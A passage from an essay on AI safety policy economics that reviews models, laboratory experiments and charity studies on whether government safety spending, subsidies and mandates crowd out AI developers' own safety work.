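| Downstream 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 | 0.24 |
| Downstream 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Upstream 0.50, downstream 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The last column shows that budgets can be a misleading measure of crowding out. Under the floor of 0.40, the companies spend 28% more on safety but sell a product that is 20% less safe, because one company now does alone the work that two had shared, which is much more expensive. A study of their combined spending would therefore find crowding in.

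Laufer and colleagues prove that, unless one company takes all the revenue, every revenue split has some weak downstream floor that backfires. With a floor just under the unregulated safety level, the upstream developer loses almost no revenue but avoids a real cost by doing less work. The harmful range is wider when the upstream developer has a larger share of revenue. In the example, it runs from 0.45 to 0.50 if that share is one-fifth, and from about 0.30 to 0.50 if it is four-fifths. They also found the backfire when they added performance as a second attribute and solved the game by computer for tens of thousands of combinations of floors and revenue splits.

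Higher floors raise safety, but the upstream developer contributes less than before until the downstream floor reaches about 0.93. Below that level, it contributes only enough to keep the downstream developer from withdrawing. If the floor exceeds 2, nobody makes the product.

These figures hold the revenue split at one half, but in the model the companies bargain over the split after the regulator announces the floor. In the worked proof, they choose the split that maximizes their joint payoff. With a floor of 0.49, the upstream share rises to about 88%, the upstream developer adds 0.245, and safety ends at 0.49, a fall of only 2%. With a floor of 0.40, the same bargaining rule would prevent the backfire altogether. If the companies cut the upstream share to just under 40%, the upstream developer no longer gains by stopping work, and together they earn 0.37 instead of at most 0.32. So the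 theorem holds for any fixed split, but safety falls substantially only if the companies can't easily renegotiate.

### Floors on both companies

With a floor of 0.50 upstream and 1.00 downstream, safety doubles and each company's payoff rises from 0.19 to 0.25. The companies could not reach this outcome by promising it to each other, because the downstream company would break its promise to add 0.50. Once the upstream developer had added its own 0.50, the downstream company would earn 0.31 by adding 0.25 and only 0.25 by keeping the promise, and the upstream developer can foresee this. Laufer and colleagues describe regulation here as a commitment device, which makes such promises credible. They prove that for any split in which both companies get something, slightly higher floors on both raise safety and both payoffs. In the example, the floors can go as high as 0.75 and 1.50 before the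 companies' payoffs fall back to their unregulated level.

This may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation. It also means that a mandate's effect depends as much on its coverage as on its strictness.

A floor on the upstream developer alone causes no crowding out in this model. The downstream firm adds 0.25 to whatever it receives, so an upstream floor of 0.50 gives final safety of 0.75. But the result depends on customers paying as much for the tenth unit of safety as for the first, which seems doubtful. Most of the crowding out in the previous section arose because extra safety was worth less when there was already plenty.

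### When the price depends on the safety work

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds no such backfire. In its economic model, one upstream developer supplies an AI model to several competing downstream firms, and safety work means collecting data and training the AI model on it. The developer does its safety work first. Each firm then bargains with the developer over an access fee, decides how much safety work to add, and competes for customers. For example, a travel agency that wants to stop its chatbot giving bad legal advice about cancelled bookings can train the AI model further itself or pay for one that needs less training.

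Accidents become rarer as safety data accumulates, but each extra unit of data prevents fewer of them. A firm therefore has a target, the point at which one more unit costs as much as the accidents it would prevent, and it makes up whatever the upstream developer has not supplied:

downstream work = target − upstream contribution (or zero, if the contribution exceeds the target)

Suppose the target is 10. Upstream data is less relevant to any one firm's task, so let its contribution be the square root of its quantity. If the upstream developer collects 16 units, they count as 4 and each firm adds 6. If a law requires it to collect 36 units, they count as 6, each firm adds 4, and the total is still 10. The firms offset the increase completely, as in the neutrality result, although this example involves no tax or concern for the public. A stricter law makes the products safer only when the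 upstream contribution exceeds 10.

The two models therefore differ on upstream floors as well as downstream ones. A floor on the upstream developer adds fully to safety in Laufer and colleagues' model, but may add nothing in Tsoy's. Even then, it could save money because every firm benefits from the same upstream data. In the example, the 20 extra upstream units save each firm 2 units, so with thirty firms and equal unit costs, the industry spends 20 upstream and saves 60 downstream.

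Downstream floors do no harm in Tsoy's model. A floor of 8 has no effect because the downstream firms would reach 10 even if the upstream developer did nothing, so the law gives the developer nothing new to rely on. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, however, the downstream firm would stop at 0.25 by itself, so a legal duty to reach 0.49 does give the upstream developer something new to rely on. A downstream floor of 12 would bind in Tsoy's model, but the upstream developer would still do at least as much as before, because every unit it supplies saves the firms work they would otherwise have to do, and it can charge for that saving.

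Tsoy attributes the backfire to quadratic costs and to the lack of a direct model of competition and bargaining. Laufer and colleagues do include a bargain, but it comes before the upstream developer's safety work, so the developer can push costs onto its partner without losing any of its agreed share. Tsoy puts the bargain after the safety work, so if the upstream developer does less of that work, firms gain less from using its AI model and pay it less.

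Changing only the bargain removes the backfire in the numerical example. Suppose the companies negotiate a one-off fee after the upstream work is complete and split the remaining gain equally. The downstream firm then keeps all the revenue from further safety, so it adds 0.50. The upstream developer adds 0.25, which brings safety to 0.75. Under a downstream floor of 0.70, the upstream developer would earn 0.105 by doing nothing and 0.1875 by adding 0.25, so it keeps working. The same is true at every other weak floor.

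The more realistic order probably depends on the contract. Anthropic has many customers without long-term commitments who can push for a lower price after trying a model, which is closer to Tsoy's order. A revenue-sharing deal signed before anyone has trained the model would be closer to Laufer and colleagues' order. Tsoy also assumes that firms know how much safety work the upstream developer has done. If they can't tell, doing less of it may not lower the developer's fee, and the backfire could return.

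### Subsidies and fines

In Tsoy's model, a subsidy can raise total safety work if it goes to the party whose extra work would not simply replace someone else's. In the example above, halving the downstream firms' cost of safety data raises their target from 10 to about 14 if accidents fall in proportion to the data. The upstream developer cuts its contribution from 4 to 2 because it can charge less for work that the firms can now do more cheaply themselves, but the total still rises by about 4.

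Halving the upstream developer's costs instead would raise its contribution from 4 to 8, but each firm would cut its own work from 6 to 2, so the total would stay at 10. The upstream subsidy raises the total only once firms have stopped doing their own safety work. Tsoy still sees a case for it because the upstream developer captures only part of the value its safety work creates for the firms. The firms would jointly gain from paying for more of this work, but each bargains separately.

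Higher fines for accidents also raise safety work in the model without using public money. But they reduce profits, as strict floors do, and could slow adoption or drive the upstream developer out of the market. Moving part of an existing liability from downstream firms to the upstream developer changes only the fee, because the developer passes the cost on.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk, however, and considers only lesser failures that more training data can reduce, such as toxic language or unqualified advice. The travel agency loses customers when its chatbot gives bad advice, but probably not when the underlying model helps a stranger make a pathogen. If downstream firms bear none of the harm, their target for preventing it is zero, so they won't pay the upstream developer to prevent it. The market would then supply no safety work of this kind, so there would be none to crowd out,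 and all the work a mandate required would add to the total. Developers already do some of this work, so they must have motives that Tsoy's model omits.

### Voluntary work that heads off regulation

One such motive is to avoid a law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, start from the fact that consumers who want regulation have to pay to organise and campaign for it. If companies voluntarily do enough, consumers would gain too little from a law to justify the campaign.

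Suppose a developer would do 20 units of safety work if nobody could regulate it. A law would require 50, but campaigning for it would cost the public the equivalent of 15 units. If the developer voluntarily does 35, the law would add only 15, so the public has no reason to campaign. The threat of the law has then raised safety work by 15 units, and the developer still does 15 fewer than the law would require. Maxwell and colleagues set out conditions under which such self-regulation leaves everyone better off, counting the costs of political influence.

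The argument implies that a weak mandate can reduce a developer's safety work. Suppose a law passes despite the developer's efforts to prevent it, and requires only 25 units. The developer no longer has a law to prevent, so it can cut its work from 35 units to 25, though that is still more than it would have done with no prospect of a law. A law that requires 50 units would still raise its effort. So would a weak law that legislators might soon tighten, since the developer would then want to prevent the stricter version.

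Maxwell and colleagues used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that companies reduced toxic releases more when that threat grew. This supports the first half of the argument, that companies act to avoid regulation. The evidence isn't conclusive, because growing membership might also mean that local customers or employees cared more about pollution. The study also didn't test whether companies cut back once a law is in place.

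The strategy works only if voluntary measures reduce the demand for laws, and there is experimental evidence that they do. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, a study in the *American Political Science Review*, presented voluntary environmental programmes to voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict rules, most strongly when every company in the industry took part. Joint commitments by the largest AI developers, like those in the White House accord, would probably have this effect. But companies would also sign such commitments if they wanted to restrain each other, so their motive can't be inferred from the signatures alone.

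Public spending can also change the threat of legislation. If legislators treat a government safety institute as an alternative to a law, developers may reduce their voluntary work even when the institute's tests replace none of their own. If developers expect the institute's findings to make legislation more likely, they have a reason to do more. Lyon and Maxwell (2012), in *Self-Regulation, Negotiated Agreements and Social Welfare*, show that when several kinds of voluntary agreement are available, the results depend critically on who moves first and who has the bargaining power. A general rule about whether pre-emption helps the public is therefore unlikely.

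### Spending safety gains on speed

A developer can also respond to outside safety work by building more capable models sooner, just as a driver with better brakes might go faster. The forum post *Notes on risk compensation* calls this risk compensation to distinguish it from crowding out.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers racing to build a new AI system. Each buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the combined performance of all the competitors, and a disaster harms every one of them. In one of their main illustrations, performance and safety each grow with the square root of the computing power devoted to them, but safety also gets harder as performance improves:

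performance ∝ √(computing power for performance)

odds of avoiding a disaster ∝ √(computing power for safety) ÷ performance^k

The exponent k measures how quickly better performance makes safety harder. Suppose computing power gets cheaper and a developer doubles the amount it uses for both performance and safety. Performance rises by 41%. If k is 1, the odds of avoiding a disaster stay the same. If k is 2, they fall by 29%, for example from 9 to 1 down to about 6.4 to 1. Jensen and colleagues find that, among identical developers, cheaper computing power reduces safety whenever k is above a threshold. The threshold is the rate at which safety improves with computing power divided by the rate at which performance does, which is 1 in this example.

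The result is a reason for caution about subsidies that developers can use for anything, such as cheap access to public supercomputers, but it does not apply directly to grants that pay only for safety work. Jensen and colleagues also solved a large set of test cases numerically rather than proving the result in general, and nobody knows the value of k for advanced AI.

A small subsidy to a single developer may reduce safety, but a large enough one can bring the chance of disaster close to zero, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can be careful without losing its lead. A large subsidy doesn't have this effect if the developer values capability for its own sake and not just as a way to win. Subsidizing the more cautious of two developers can also reduce safety, since its rival may neglect safety to keep up. In many of the cases that Jensen and colleagues solved,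 a subsidy did more for safety when it went to the developer that feared disaster less, because the resulting lead relieved that developer of competitive pressure.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, study races between states and find that even when an improvement affects only safety, risk compensation can weaken or reverse its benefit. This can happen when the improvement makes the riskiest technologies safer and competitors were not yet deploying them. Suppose a state uses a cautious system with a 1% chance of disaster because a more powerful one carries a 10% chance. If researchers halve the danger of the powerful system and the state then judges the risk worth taking, the chance of disaster rises from 1% to 5%. If the researchers had cut the danger to 0.5%, the switch would have made everyone safer.

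A complete reversal is probably rare. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a related model of the trade-off between safety and performance, in which a complete reversal requires both a safety improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for who wins the race. The post describes this as highly unlikely in practice. Partial compensation is more plausible, especially when a developer could already build a more capable system but is holding it back.

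How much of a safety gain a developer uses to move faster also depends on how it makes decisions. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* distinguishes better safety techniques, which provide more safety for a given loss of usefulness, from a greater willingness to give up usefulness. Suppose a developer accepts a ten-week delay to test a model, and a government institute publishes a method that does the same testing in half the time. A developer aiming for a fixed level of safety would release the model five weeks earlier, but one that had set aside ten weeks for testing would do twice as much of it.

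A mandate can prevent some risk compensation, depending on what it requires. If the law requires a fixed amount of testing, a developer can comply and still put all the resources it saves into a more capable model. Under a legal limit on risk, a more capable model needs more safety work before release, but regulators have to measure risk well enough to enforce the limit.

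## Laboratory experiments on crowding out

The models in the last two sections predict how contributors will respond from assumptions about what they want. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the tax, decides where the money goes and sees what each participant gives. Giving by participants who pay no tax indicates what the others would have given without it. The drawback is that nearly all the participants are students playing for small sums.

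### A tax on tokens

In *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, Andreoni (1993) put students into groups of three and gave each student seven tokens. Students chose how many tokens to contribute to the group, using a printed table that showed what every combination of contributions would pay. If all three acted in their own self-interest, each would contribute three tokens and earn 61 cents. If all three contributed six, each would earn 109 cents, but any one of them could earn more by contributing less.

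In other groups, everyone had to contribute two tokens as a tax and could add up to five more. A student who would have given three tokens without the tax could add just one and end up in the same position, as the neutrality result predicts.

The experiment used 108 students from economics courses, who played 20 rounds and changed partners every four. Without a tax, students contributed 2.78 tokens on average. When a tax required them to contribute two tokens, they voluntarily added an average of 1.35. The tax therefore reduced voluntary contributions by 1.43 tokens, a crowd-out rate of 71.5%. In the last round with each set of partners, the rate was 84%.

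Some of the gap between 71.5% and 100% arises because students who would have given less than two tokens can't fully offset a tax of two. About 16% of the choices in the untaxed groups were for no tokens or one. If every student had offset as much of the tax as possible, the average contribution, tax included, would still have risen by about 0.25 tokens, and the crowding-out rate would have been about 87%. The rest of the gap comes from taxed students being more generous. They contributed four or more tokens, tax included, in 39% of their choices, compared with 26% in the untaxed groups.

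Andreoni suggests that the tax made generosity safer, because everyone knew that their partners would contribute at least two tokens. A developer that holds back on safety work because its rivals might do none could respond to a mandate in the same way. Students in other groups faced a mandate to contribute at least two tokens instead of a tax, and the average was the same as with the tax, 3.35 tokens.

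Other experimenters have found higher rates of crowding out with similar games. Sutter and Weck-Hannemann repeated the experiment in *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis* and found almost complete crowding out. Chan, Godby and colleagues (1998) used two tax sizes and a wider range of possible contributions in *Crowding Out Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods*. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues report that the published version of that study found rates of 96% and 67%, depending on the size of the tax.

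### Gifts to another person

People's motives are hard to infer from the token game. Bolton and Katok (1998), in *An experimental test of the crowding out hypothesis*, point out that some students may want their partners to earn as much as they do. If all three members of a group feel this way, they can settle on three, four or five tokens each, with or without the tax. Almost any crowd-out rate is then possible, even if nobody gets satisfaction from the act of giving.

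They therefore used a simpler task, the dictator game, in which only one person makes a decision. One student started with $18 and another with $2, and the first could give the second as much of the $18 as they liked. In a second version, the starting amounts were $15 and $5, as if a tax had already moved $3 from the first student to the second. A donor who cared only about how much each person ended up with would give $3 less in the second version, or nothing if they would have given less than $3 in the first.

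The crowd-out rate was 73.7%. The evidence that the true rate was below 100% is fairly weak, since the difference was statistically significant only after Bolton and Katok combined two groups of donors. The most common gift among those who gave anything left both students with $10. These donors gave $8 in one version and $5 in the other, which is complete crowding out, so the rate fell below 100% because of everyone else. The rate looks very close to the one in the token game, but Bolton and Katok warn that this may be a coincidence. They adjusted for donors who would have given less than the tax, while Andreoni did not.

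### Knowing who pays

In *An experimental test of the crowding out hypothesis*, Eckel, Grossman and Johnston (2005) kept the same starting amounts but replaced the second student with a charity that the participant chose from a list. Some participants learned only how much they and the charity had. Others were told that the experimenters had taxed their $20 and given the proceeds to the charity. The crowd-out rate was close to zero when the experimenters didn't mention a tax and nearly 100% when they did, although the amounts were identical in both cases and every model in the earlier sections therefore predicts the same rate.

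Participants who heard about the tax seem to have counted it as part of their own gift. Developers probably don't think of AISI's budget as their own money, since they pay so little of the tax that funds it. If a government charged developers a fee for each test, a manager could more easily argue that the company had already paid for its safety work. But a company with an accounts department should be less sensitive to wording than a student making a single decision, so the gap between the two cases is likely smaller for developers.

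Crowding out can also be high when nobody mentions a tax. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues paired each of 85 students with a child whose home had been badly damaged by fire. The students could give money to the American Red Cross to buy books for that child. A research foundation also gave a fixed sum, and the students knew that nobody else would contribute. Each student made six decisions with different amounts of money. In four of them the student had $40, and only the foundation's gift changed:

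| Foundation's gift | Average student gift | Crowd-out rate since the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $4 | $24.84 | – |
| $10 | $21.56 | 55% |
| $28 | $17.01 | 25% |
| $34 | $14.84 | 36% |

These rates are for outside money, because the students did not pay for the increase in the foundation's gift. In the other two decisions the student had $46, which allowed the experiment to measure the effect of a tax. When the foundation's gift rose from $4 to $10 and the student's money fell by the same $6, the crowd-out rate was 94%. When the gift rose from $28 to $34, it was 77%. Adjusting for students who gave nothing or everything raises these rates to 97% and 82%. The taxed and untaxed rates differ by about 40 percentage points, which matches the finding that students gave away about 40 cents of each extra dollar they received.

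Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues count the fall from 97% to 82% as evidence for impure altruism. In the table, however, the rate is lowest in the middle step, which they did not analyse separately, and then rises again. Over the whole increase from $4 to $34 it was 33%, so an estimate based only on the first $6 would have been much too high.

Crowding out came close to 100% here without any mention of a tax, but it was close to zero in the charity experiment. One likely reason is that the foundation's money replaced the student's own gift more directly. A child who gets $6 more in books from the foundation clearly needs less from the student, the only other donor, whereas $3 more makes no visible difference to a large charity. Students in the book experiment also made all their decisions in one sitting, so they could compare the amounts.

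A government test of a developer's own model is more like the books, since the developer can see exactly which of its own tests it no longer needs to run. A grant for alignment research at a university is more like $3 for a large charity. This suggests that government testing crowds out more of developers' own effort than government funding of basic research does. The theory implied the opposite, because developers gain less privately from basic research, so it is unclear which type of work the state is more likely to displace.

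Individuals also differed widely from these averages. When Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues estimated each student's motives separately, 37 of the 85 appeared to care only about how much the child received. Another 33 also valued their own gift for its own sake, and 8 cared only about their own gift. Such differences average out across many donors, but with only half a dozen leading AI developers, the overall rate of crowding out could depend on the motives of one or two.

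Private effort can fall before the state has spent anything. In the experiment reported in *Crowding Out in Public Goods with a Provision Point Technology*, a group had to raise a certain amount to get a public good. If it failed, the government provided the good anyway and taxed everyone for it. People contributed less than in groups that would have received nothing if they failed. A developer that expects a government institute to catch whatever its own testers miss has a similar reason to do less. The crowd-out rate can't measure this effect, because the expectation of public spending causes the fall and the spending may never happen.

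### Minimum contributions

The closest laboratory equivalent of a mandate is a rule that everyone must contribute a minimum amount. Kocher, Martinsson and colleagues (2016), in *Is there a hidden cost of imposing a minimum contribution level*, tested two such rules on 144 students in Beijing. Each student had 20 tokens and was in a group of four. Every token contributed paid 0.6 tokens to each member, so the group received 2.4 tokens but the contributor lost 0.4. A selfish student would therefore contribute nothing. Each student played once without a minimum and once with a minimum of either 2 or 7 tokens.

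In *The hidden costs of imposing minimum contributions to a global public good*, Abraham, Glejtková and Krčál (2025) gave 309 participants in the Czech city of Brno 1,000 crowns each (about €40) to keep or spend on a real public good, the cancelling of carbon emission permits. Each participant had a one-in-ten chance that the experimenters would carry out their choice. Participants first chose freely, then with minimum contributions of 10% and 30%.

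The table gives average contributions as a percentage of what each participant had. The third column covers only people who had freely given more than the minimum. For the carbon experiment, that column includes only groups in which a random draw set the minimum.

| Public good | Minimum | People already above it | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens | 10% | 54 → 46 | 38 → 38 |
| Tokens | 35% | 62 → 60 | 42 → 55 |
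| Carbon permits | 10% | 44 → 40 | 34 → 32 |
| Carbon permits | 30% | 55 → 52 | 34 → 41 |

The high minimum raised the total in both experiments. The low minimum barely changed it in the token game and reduced it in the carbon experiment. If every student below the two-token minimum had moved up to it and nobody else had changed, the average would have risen by 0.50 tokens. It rose by only 0.11, so cuts by other students offset 78% of the required increase. By the same calculation, the seven-token minimum would have added 1.71 tokens, but it added 2.48, which is crowding in.

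The third column probably exaggerates the cuts in the token game. Someone who gives a lot on one occasion for no strong reason will tend to give less on the next, whatever the rules, and someone who gives nothing will tend to give more. This would also help explain why students who had freely given two tokens or fewer raised their average from 0.36 to 4.50 when the rule required only two. In the carbon experiment, people who started below the minimum rarely went past it, so this drift explains less there. It also can't explain the fall in the total, because it should cancel out across participants.

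Expectations about other people may explain part of the fall. Abraham and colleagues asked participants to predict what the other two members of their group would give. Under the low minimum, people who had freely given more than 10% expected the others to cut their contributions by 20%. They cut their own by 10%, while the average contribution across all participants fell by less than 4%. People who expected less from others also gave less, although the experiment can't show which caused which. Concern for reputation didn't prevent the cuts, even though participants knew their group would see their contributions next to their photographs.

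AI developers can't easily see one another's safety budgets, so a weak law could likewise lead them to conclude that their rivals are doing only the minimum. The safety plans that SB 53 requires developers to publish might reduce that risk if they showed that rivals were still doing more.

It may also matter whether contributors want the rule. Kocher and colleagues ran a second experiment with 96 students and let one randomly chosen member decide whether the group would have a minimum. Two-thirds preferred the low minimum to none, and seven-eighths preferred the high one. Students who had been giving more than the minimum did not cut back significantly in either case. But this experiment came later than the first and may have had a different mix of students. Also, in the carbon experiment, a vote on the level of the minimum made no difference.

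Minimum contributions can also guide people's sense of what is fair. *Mandatory minimum contributions, heterogeneous endowments and voluntary public-good provision* covers groups in which some people start with more money than others. The minimums acted as a norm and could raise the group's average contribution, particularly when they rose progressively with a person's starting money. This is mildly encouraging for laws that place heavier duties on larger developers.

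The main lesson for a legislator is to find out how much safety work developers already do before setting a minimum. If the minimum is well below the current level, few companies would have to do more and many could cut back. Laboratory conditions are also more favorable to mandates than real ones, because a token counts only once and nobody can avoid the rule. A developer can relabel existing work as compliance or shift staff to required work from research the law doesn't mention, so the offset could be larger in practice than in these experiments.

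### From students to AI developers

The most relevant laboratory rates for a government institute funded by general taxpayers are probably those for outside money in the book experiment, between 25% and 55%. The rates of 70% and above mostly come from experiments in which the contributors themselves paid the tax. But if developers behave more like profit-maximising companies than donors, who pays matters less and the higher rates become more relevant.

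The rate of crowding out should be lower for AI safety work than in the token game, which leaves out developers' private returns and the imperfect match between state and private work. Andreoni notes that the laboratory also removes social pressure and commitment to a cause, which may be why studies of real charities had found much lower rates.

The larger stakes, however, probably make developers more likely than the students to cut their own effort in response to government work. Students in the token game earned an average of $13.36 for an hour and forty minutes, so a student who failed to offset the tax lost very little. A developer could free millions of dollars' worth of computing power by dropping tests that the government already runs, and it employs people to look for such savings.

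Participants in these experiments also knew exactly how large the public contribution was. A developer is in a similar position when the state tests the developer's own model, but not when the state funds research or tests rivals' models. A developer can't deliberately offset work it doesn't know about, so the rate of crowding out should be lower for those kinds of spending, unless the developer overestimates how much the state is doing.

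Competition could raise or lower the rate of crowding out. Unlike students in the token game, AI developers compete for customers. A developer that spends less time on testing may release its model before a rival does, which makes it more tempting to cut back when the state takes over some of the work. A mandate that covers every rival reduces this temptation and gives the kind of reassurance that may have made taxed students more generous. Developers also expect to face the same rivals for years, so they are more like students in the early rounds with a set of partners, when crowding out was lower, than students in the last round.

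Finally, a student can change a contribution in seconds, while managers and committees have to approve a company's budget, often once a year. Safety staff whose tests have become redundant will usually propose other safety work before giving up their budget. Crowding out should therefore be low at first. But over several years the company can leave vacancies unfilled and give new computing power to other teams, so a study of an institute's first year would probably underestimate the eventual rate.

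## Government grants and charitable giving

Despite decades of data, studies of real charities have produced much less consistent results than laboratory experiments. De Wit and Bekkers (2017), in *Government support and charitable donations*, pooled earlier estimates of how private giving changes with government support. About two-thirds of the estimates showed crowding out and one-third showed crowding in. For each extra dollar of government support, private donations fell by an average of 64 cents in experiments but rose by an average of 6 cents in nonexperimental studies.

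De Wit and colleagues estimate the experimental average fairly precisely, with a 95% confidence interval of 58 to 70 cents. The non-experimental average depends more on what researchers count as government support. Studies of subsidies to organisations were less likely to find crowding out than studies of direct government spending. If AI safety followed the same pattern, a government institute's own testing would displace more private work than its grants would. But the studies also differ in country, cause and method, so this comparison is weak evidence.

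### Why the two averages disagree

Part of the gap is probably because real donors don't know about government grants, since they seem to react when they do hear about public money. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?*, an updated review, describes a study of American states that use lottery revenue to pay for education. The revenue reduced people's donations to education by 8%, partly because some states advertised where the lottery money went.

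Governments also don't hand out grants at random. The same factors can raise both grants and donations, which can hide crowding out. A hurricane brings in both, and a well-run charity is good at attracting both. Payne (2009), in *Does Government Funding Change Behavior?*, adds that the people who donate to a cause also vote for the politicians who fund it.

To get around this, economists look for an instrument, which is something that changes a charity's grant but has no other connection with its donations. A common choice is the seniority of a state's members of Congress, since senior members can steer more federal money to their states. The researcher predicts each charity's grant from the instrument, then checks whether donations move with the predicted grant. Need and quality should no longer distort the result, because the predicted grant doesn't depend on them.

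In Payne's early work, a simple comparison of American charities found no crowding out, but an estimate using an instrumental variable was around 50%. Payne's review puts the results of several better-designed studies at 40 to 70 cents per dollar, close to the laboratory average. The IZA World of Labor review, by contrast, describes most estimates from real donations as small. According to both reviews, much of the crowding out in the larger estimates comes from the behaviour of charities themselves.

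### Public radio and the New Deal

Kingma (1989), in *An Accurate Measurement of the Crowd-Out Effect, Income Effect, and Price Effect*, criticized earlier studies for relying on imperfect data. Kingma used better data from American public radio, matching each household's gifts with its station's revenue, including government grants. The study found partial crowding out, and its estimate became a benchmark for later work. Manzoor and Straub (2005), in *The robustness of Kingma’s crowd-out estimate*, reproduced the estimate from the original data, but it did not hold up when they applied the same method to very similar data from 1996. Matching households to stations also doesn't account for a station's popularity, since one with loyal listeners may attract both more gifts and more grants.

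In *Faith-Based Charity and Crowd Out During the Great Depression*, Gruber and Hungerman (2005) studied a much larger change in public spending. Under the New Deal, American governments spent about $2 billion a year on relief between 1933 and 1939, up from comparatively little before. Churches had been an important source of help for the poor. Gruber and Hungerman used the yearbooks of six large Protestant denominations to work out how much churches in each state spent, apart from their own running costs, from 1929 to 1939.

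The Depression itself could have reduced church charity, so they needed an instrument. They used how long a state's representatives had served on the House Appropriations Committee, which had great influence over relief spending. The committee's chairman, James Buchanan of Texas, died unexpectedly in 1937. Relief spending in Texas fell by 15% the following year, compared with an average of 2.5% in other states. His death presumably had no direct effect on how much Texan churches wanted to help the poor.

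For each extra dollar of relief per person, churches spent 5.7 cents less per member. About half of Americans belonged to a church, so the crowd-out rate was about 3%. A second instrument, based on legal limits on state borrowing, gave a rate of about 6%.

The New Deal reduced church charity by about 30%, which accounts for virtually all of its decline in those years. The crowd-out rate was only 3% because churches had spent just $180 million or so a year on charity before the New Deal, less than a tenth of the relief spending that followed. Even if they had stopped completely, the rate could not have gone much above 9%. The true effect may have been larger, because the church figures include foreign missions and other spending that local relief would not replace.

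In AI safety, unlike in charitable giving, the new government money is small relative to what a single developer contributes. If Britain spreads its new money for AISI over three years, Anthropic could offset the whole annual increase by cutting its safety computing by 5% to 9%. The crowd-out rate would then be 100%, but outsiders might not notice the cut.

The size of the change in government spending may also matter. Gruber and Hungerman compare their New Deal result with Hungerman's study of the 1996 welfare reform, which cut benefits for immigrants. Churches in one denomination replaced 20 to 38 cents of each dollar the government withdrew. This figure may be higher because the 1996 change was much smaller than the New Deal, so the churches could replace a larger share of it.

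### Charities that stop asking

Charities put a lot of effort into asking for donations, but most theories of crowding out assume that donors decide how much to give without being asked. Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, studied how much of the fall in donations after a government grant comes from donors and how much from charities that stop asking.

Their earlier study, from 2003, covered 233 arts organisations and 534 social-service organisations over 14 years. A $1,000 grant reduced spending on fundraising by $265 in the arts and by $54 in social services. The 2011 study used tax returns from 1985 to 2002 for 8,062 American charities, mostly in social services, and covered donations as well as fundraising. On average, these charities received $905,000 a year in grants and $787,000 in donations, and spent $91,000 on fundraising.

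A simple comparison suggested slight crowding in, of 2.5 cents per dollar. Andreoni and Payne then used congressional seniority as an instrument for grants. For fundraising, they used a charity's debts and its bills for rent and heating, which put pressure on it to raise more money. This let them estimate three things separately:

1. A dollar of grant money reduces total donations by 75.7 cents.
2. A dollar of grant money reduces spending on fundraising by 14.1 cents.
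3. A dollar spent on fundraising brings in $5.64 of donations.

The second and third estimates together give the donations lost because the charity asks for less, which come to about 80 cents. This is slightly more than the total fall, so donors themselves must have given a little more after the grant. The effects of a $1,000 grant are as follows:

| Effect of a $1,000 grant | Change |
| --- | --- |
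| Donations lost through less fundraising | −$798 |
| Donors' own reaction to the grant | +$41 |
| Total donations | −$757 |
| Money saved on fundraising | +$141 |
| Extra money for the charity's work | +$384 |

Charity managers can't keep any surplus, and many see fundraising as a necessary evil. Organisations that rate charities also mark them down for spending too much on it. Many charities therefore seem to raise what they need and then stop. A grant lets them stop sooner, even if that means giving up $5.64 in donations to save a dollar on fundraising.

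The overall rate is quite uncertain, as the standard error implies a 95% range from about 18 cents to $1.34 per dollar. Adding environmental charities to the sample raised the estimate from 76% to 126%, but excluding natural resources charities brought it back to 72%. The instrument for grants also had an unexpected effect, because charities in states with more senior representatives received less money. Andreoni and Payne suggest that senior members may have steered federal money into programmes that bypass charities. The fundraising result is more robust, since reduced fundraising accounted for at least 72% of the fall in donations in every version they tried.

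These figures describe individual charities, and the loss to charity as a whole is probably smaller. Some fundraising only moves gifts from one charity to another, so when one charity stops asking, some of its donors may give elsewhere.

What a government can do about the fall in donations depends on its cause. If donors were giving less because they felt they had already paid through their taxes, a charity could do little about it. But if the charity is asking for less, the government can make the grant conditional on continued fundraising, or require the charity to match part of the grant with new donations. On Andreoni and Payne's estimates, a charity that kept up its fundraising after a $1,000 grant would keep all its donations and gain another $41.

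### Non-profit AI evaluators

The closest parallel in AI safety is a non-profit that evaluates models and receives a government grant. If it behaved like the average American charity, a £1 million grant would reduce its donations by £757,000 and its fundraising costs by £141,000, leaving £384,000 more for testing.

But donations could fall for different reasons in AI safety. A group that does such specialised work is likely to rely on a few foundations and wealthy individuals rather than thousands of small donors. Its fundraising may consist of a handful of proposals and meetings, so cutting back after a grant would save it little money, and skipping one proposal could lose it a lot. Foundations are also more likely than ordinary donors to know about the grant. Andreoni, Payne and Smith (2014), in *Do grants to charities crowd out other income?*, cite evidence from Canada that charities'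 income from foundations fell after government grants. A programme officer who reads an evaluator's accounts could easily decide that another group needs the money more. Donors' own reactions, which hardly mattered in the American data, could therefore cause much of any crowding out here.

Some evaluators may also charge developers for tests or ask them for free computing power. An evaluator with a state grant might stop doing either. Developers would then spend less on safety without having decided to rely on the government. This drop in spending would count as a loss in the crowd-out rate, but the evaluator would depend less on the companies it judges, so the public might still be better off.

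If a government required an evaluator to match its grant with private money, the easiest source might be the developers it evaluates. The government would avoid pushing the evaluator towards developers if it instead required it to keep seeking money from foundations.

A developer's internal safety team is only roughly comparable to a charity. Both have to ask for money, and a safety manager who expects a government institute to run certain tests may ask for fewer staff. But a grant gives a charity money, so it can stop fundraising, whereas a safety team receives no money when the government tests a model and still needs the company to fund its other work.

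### Lottery grants in Britain

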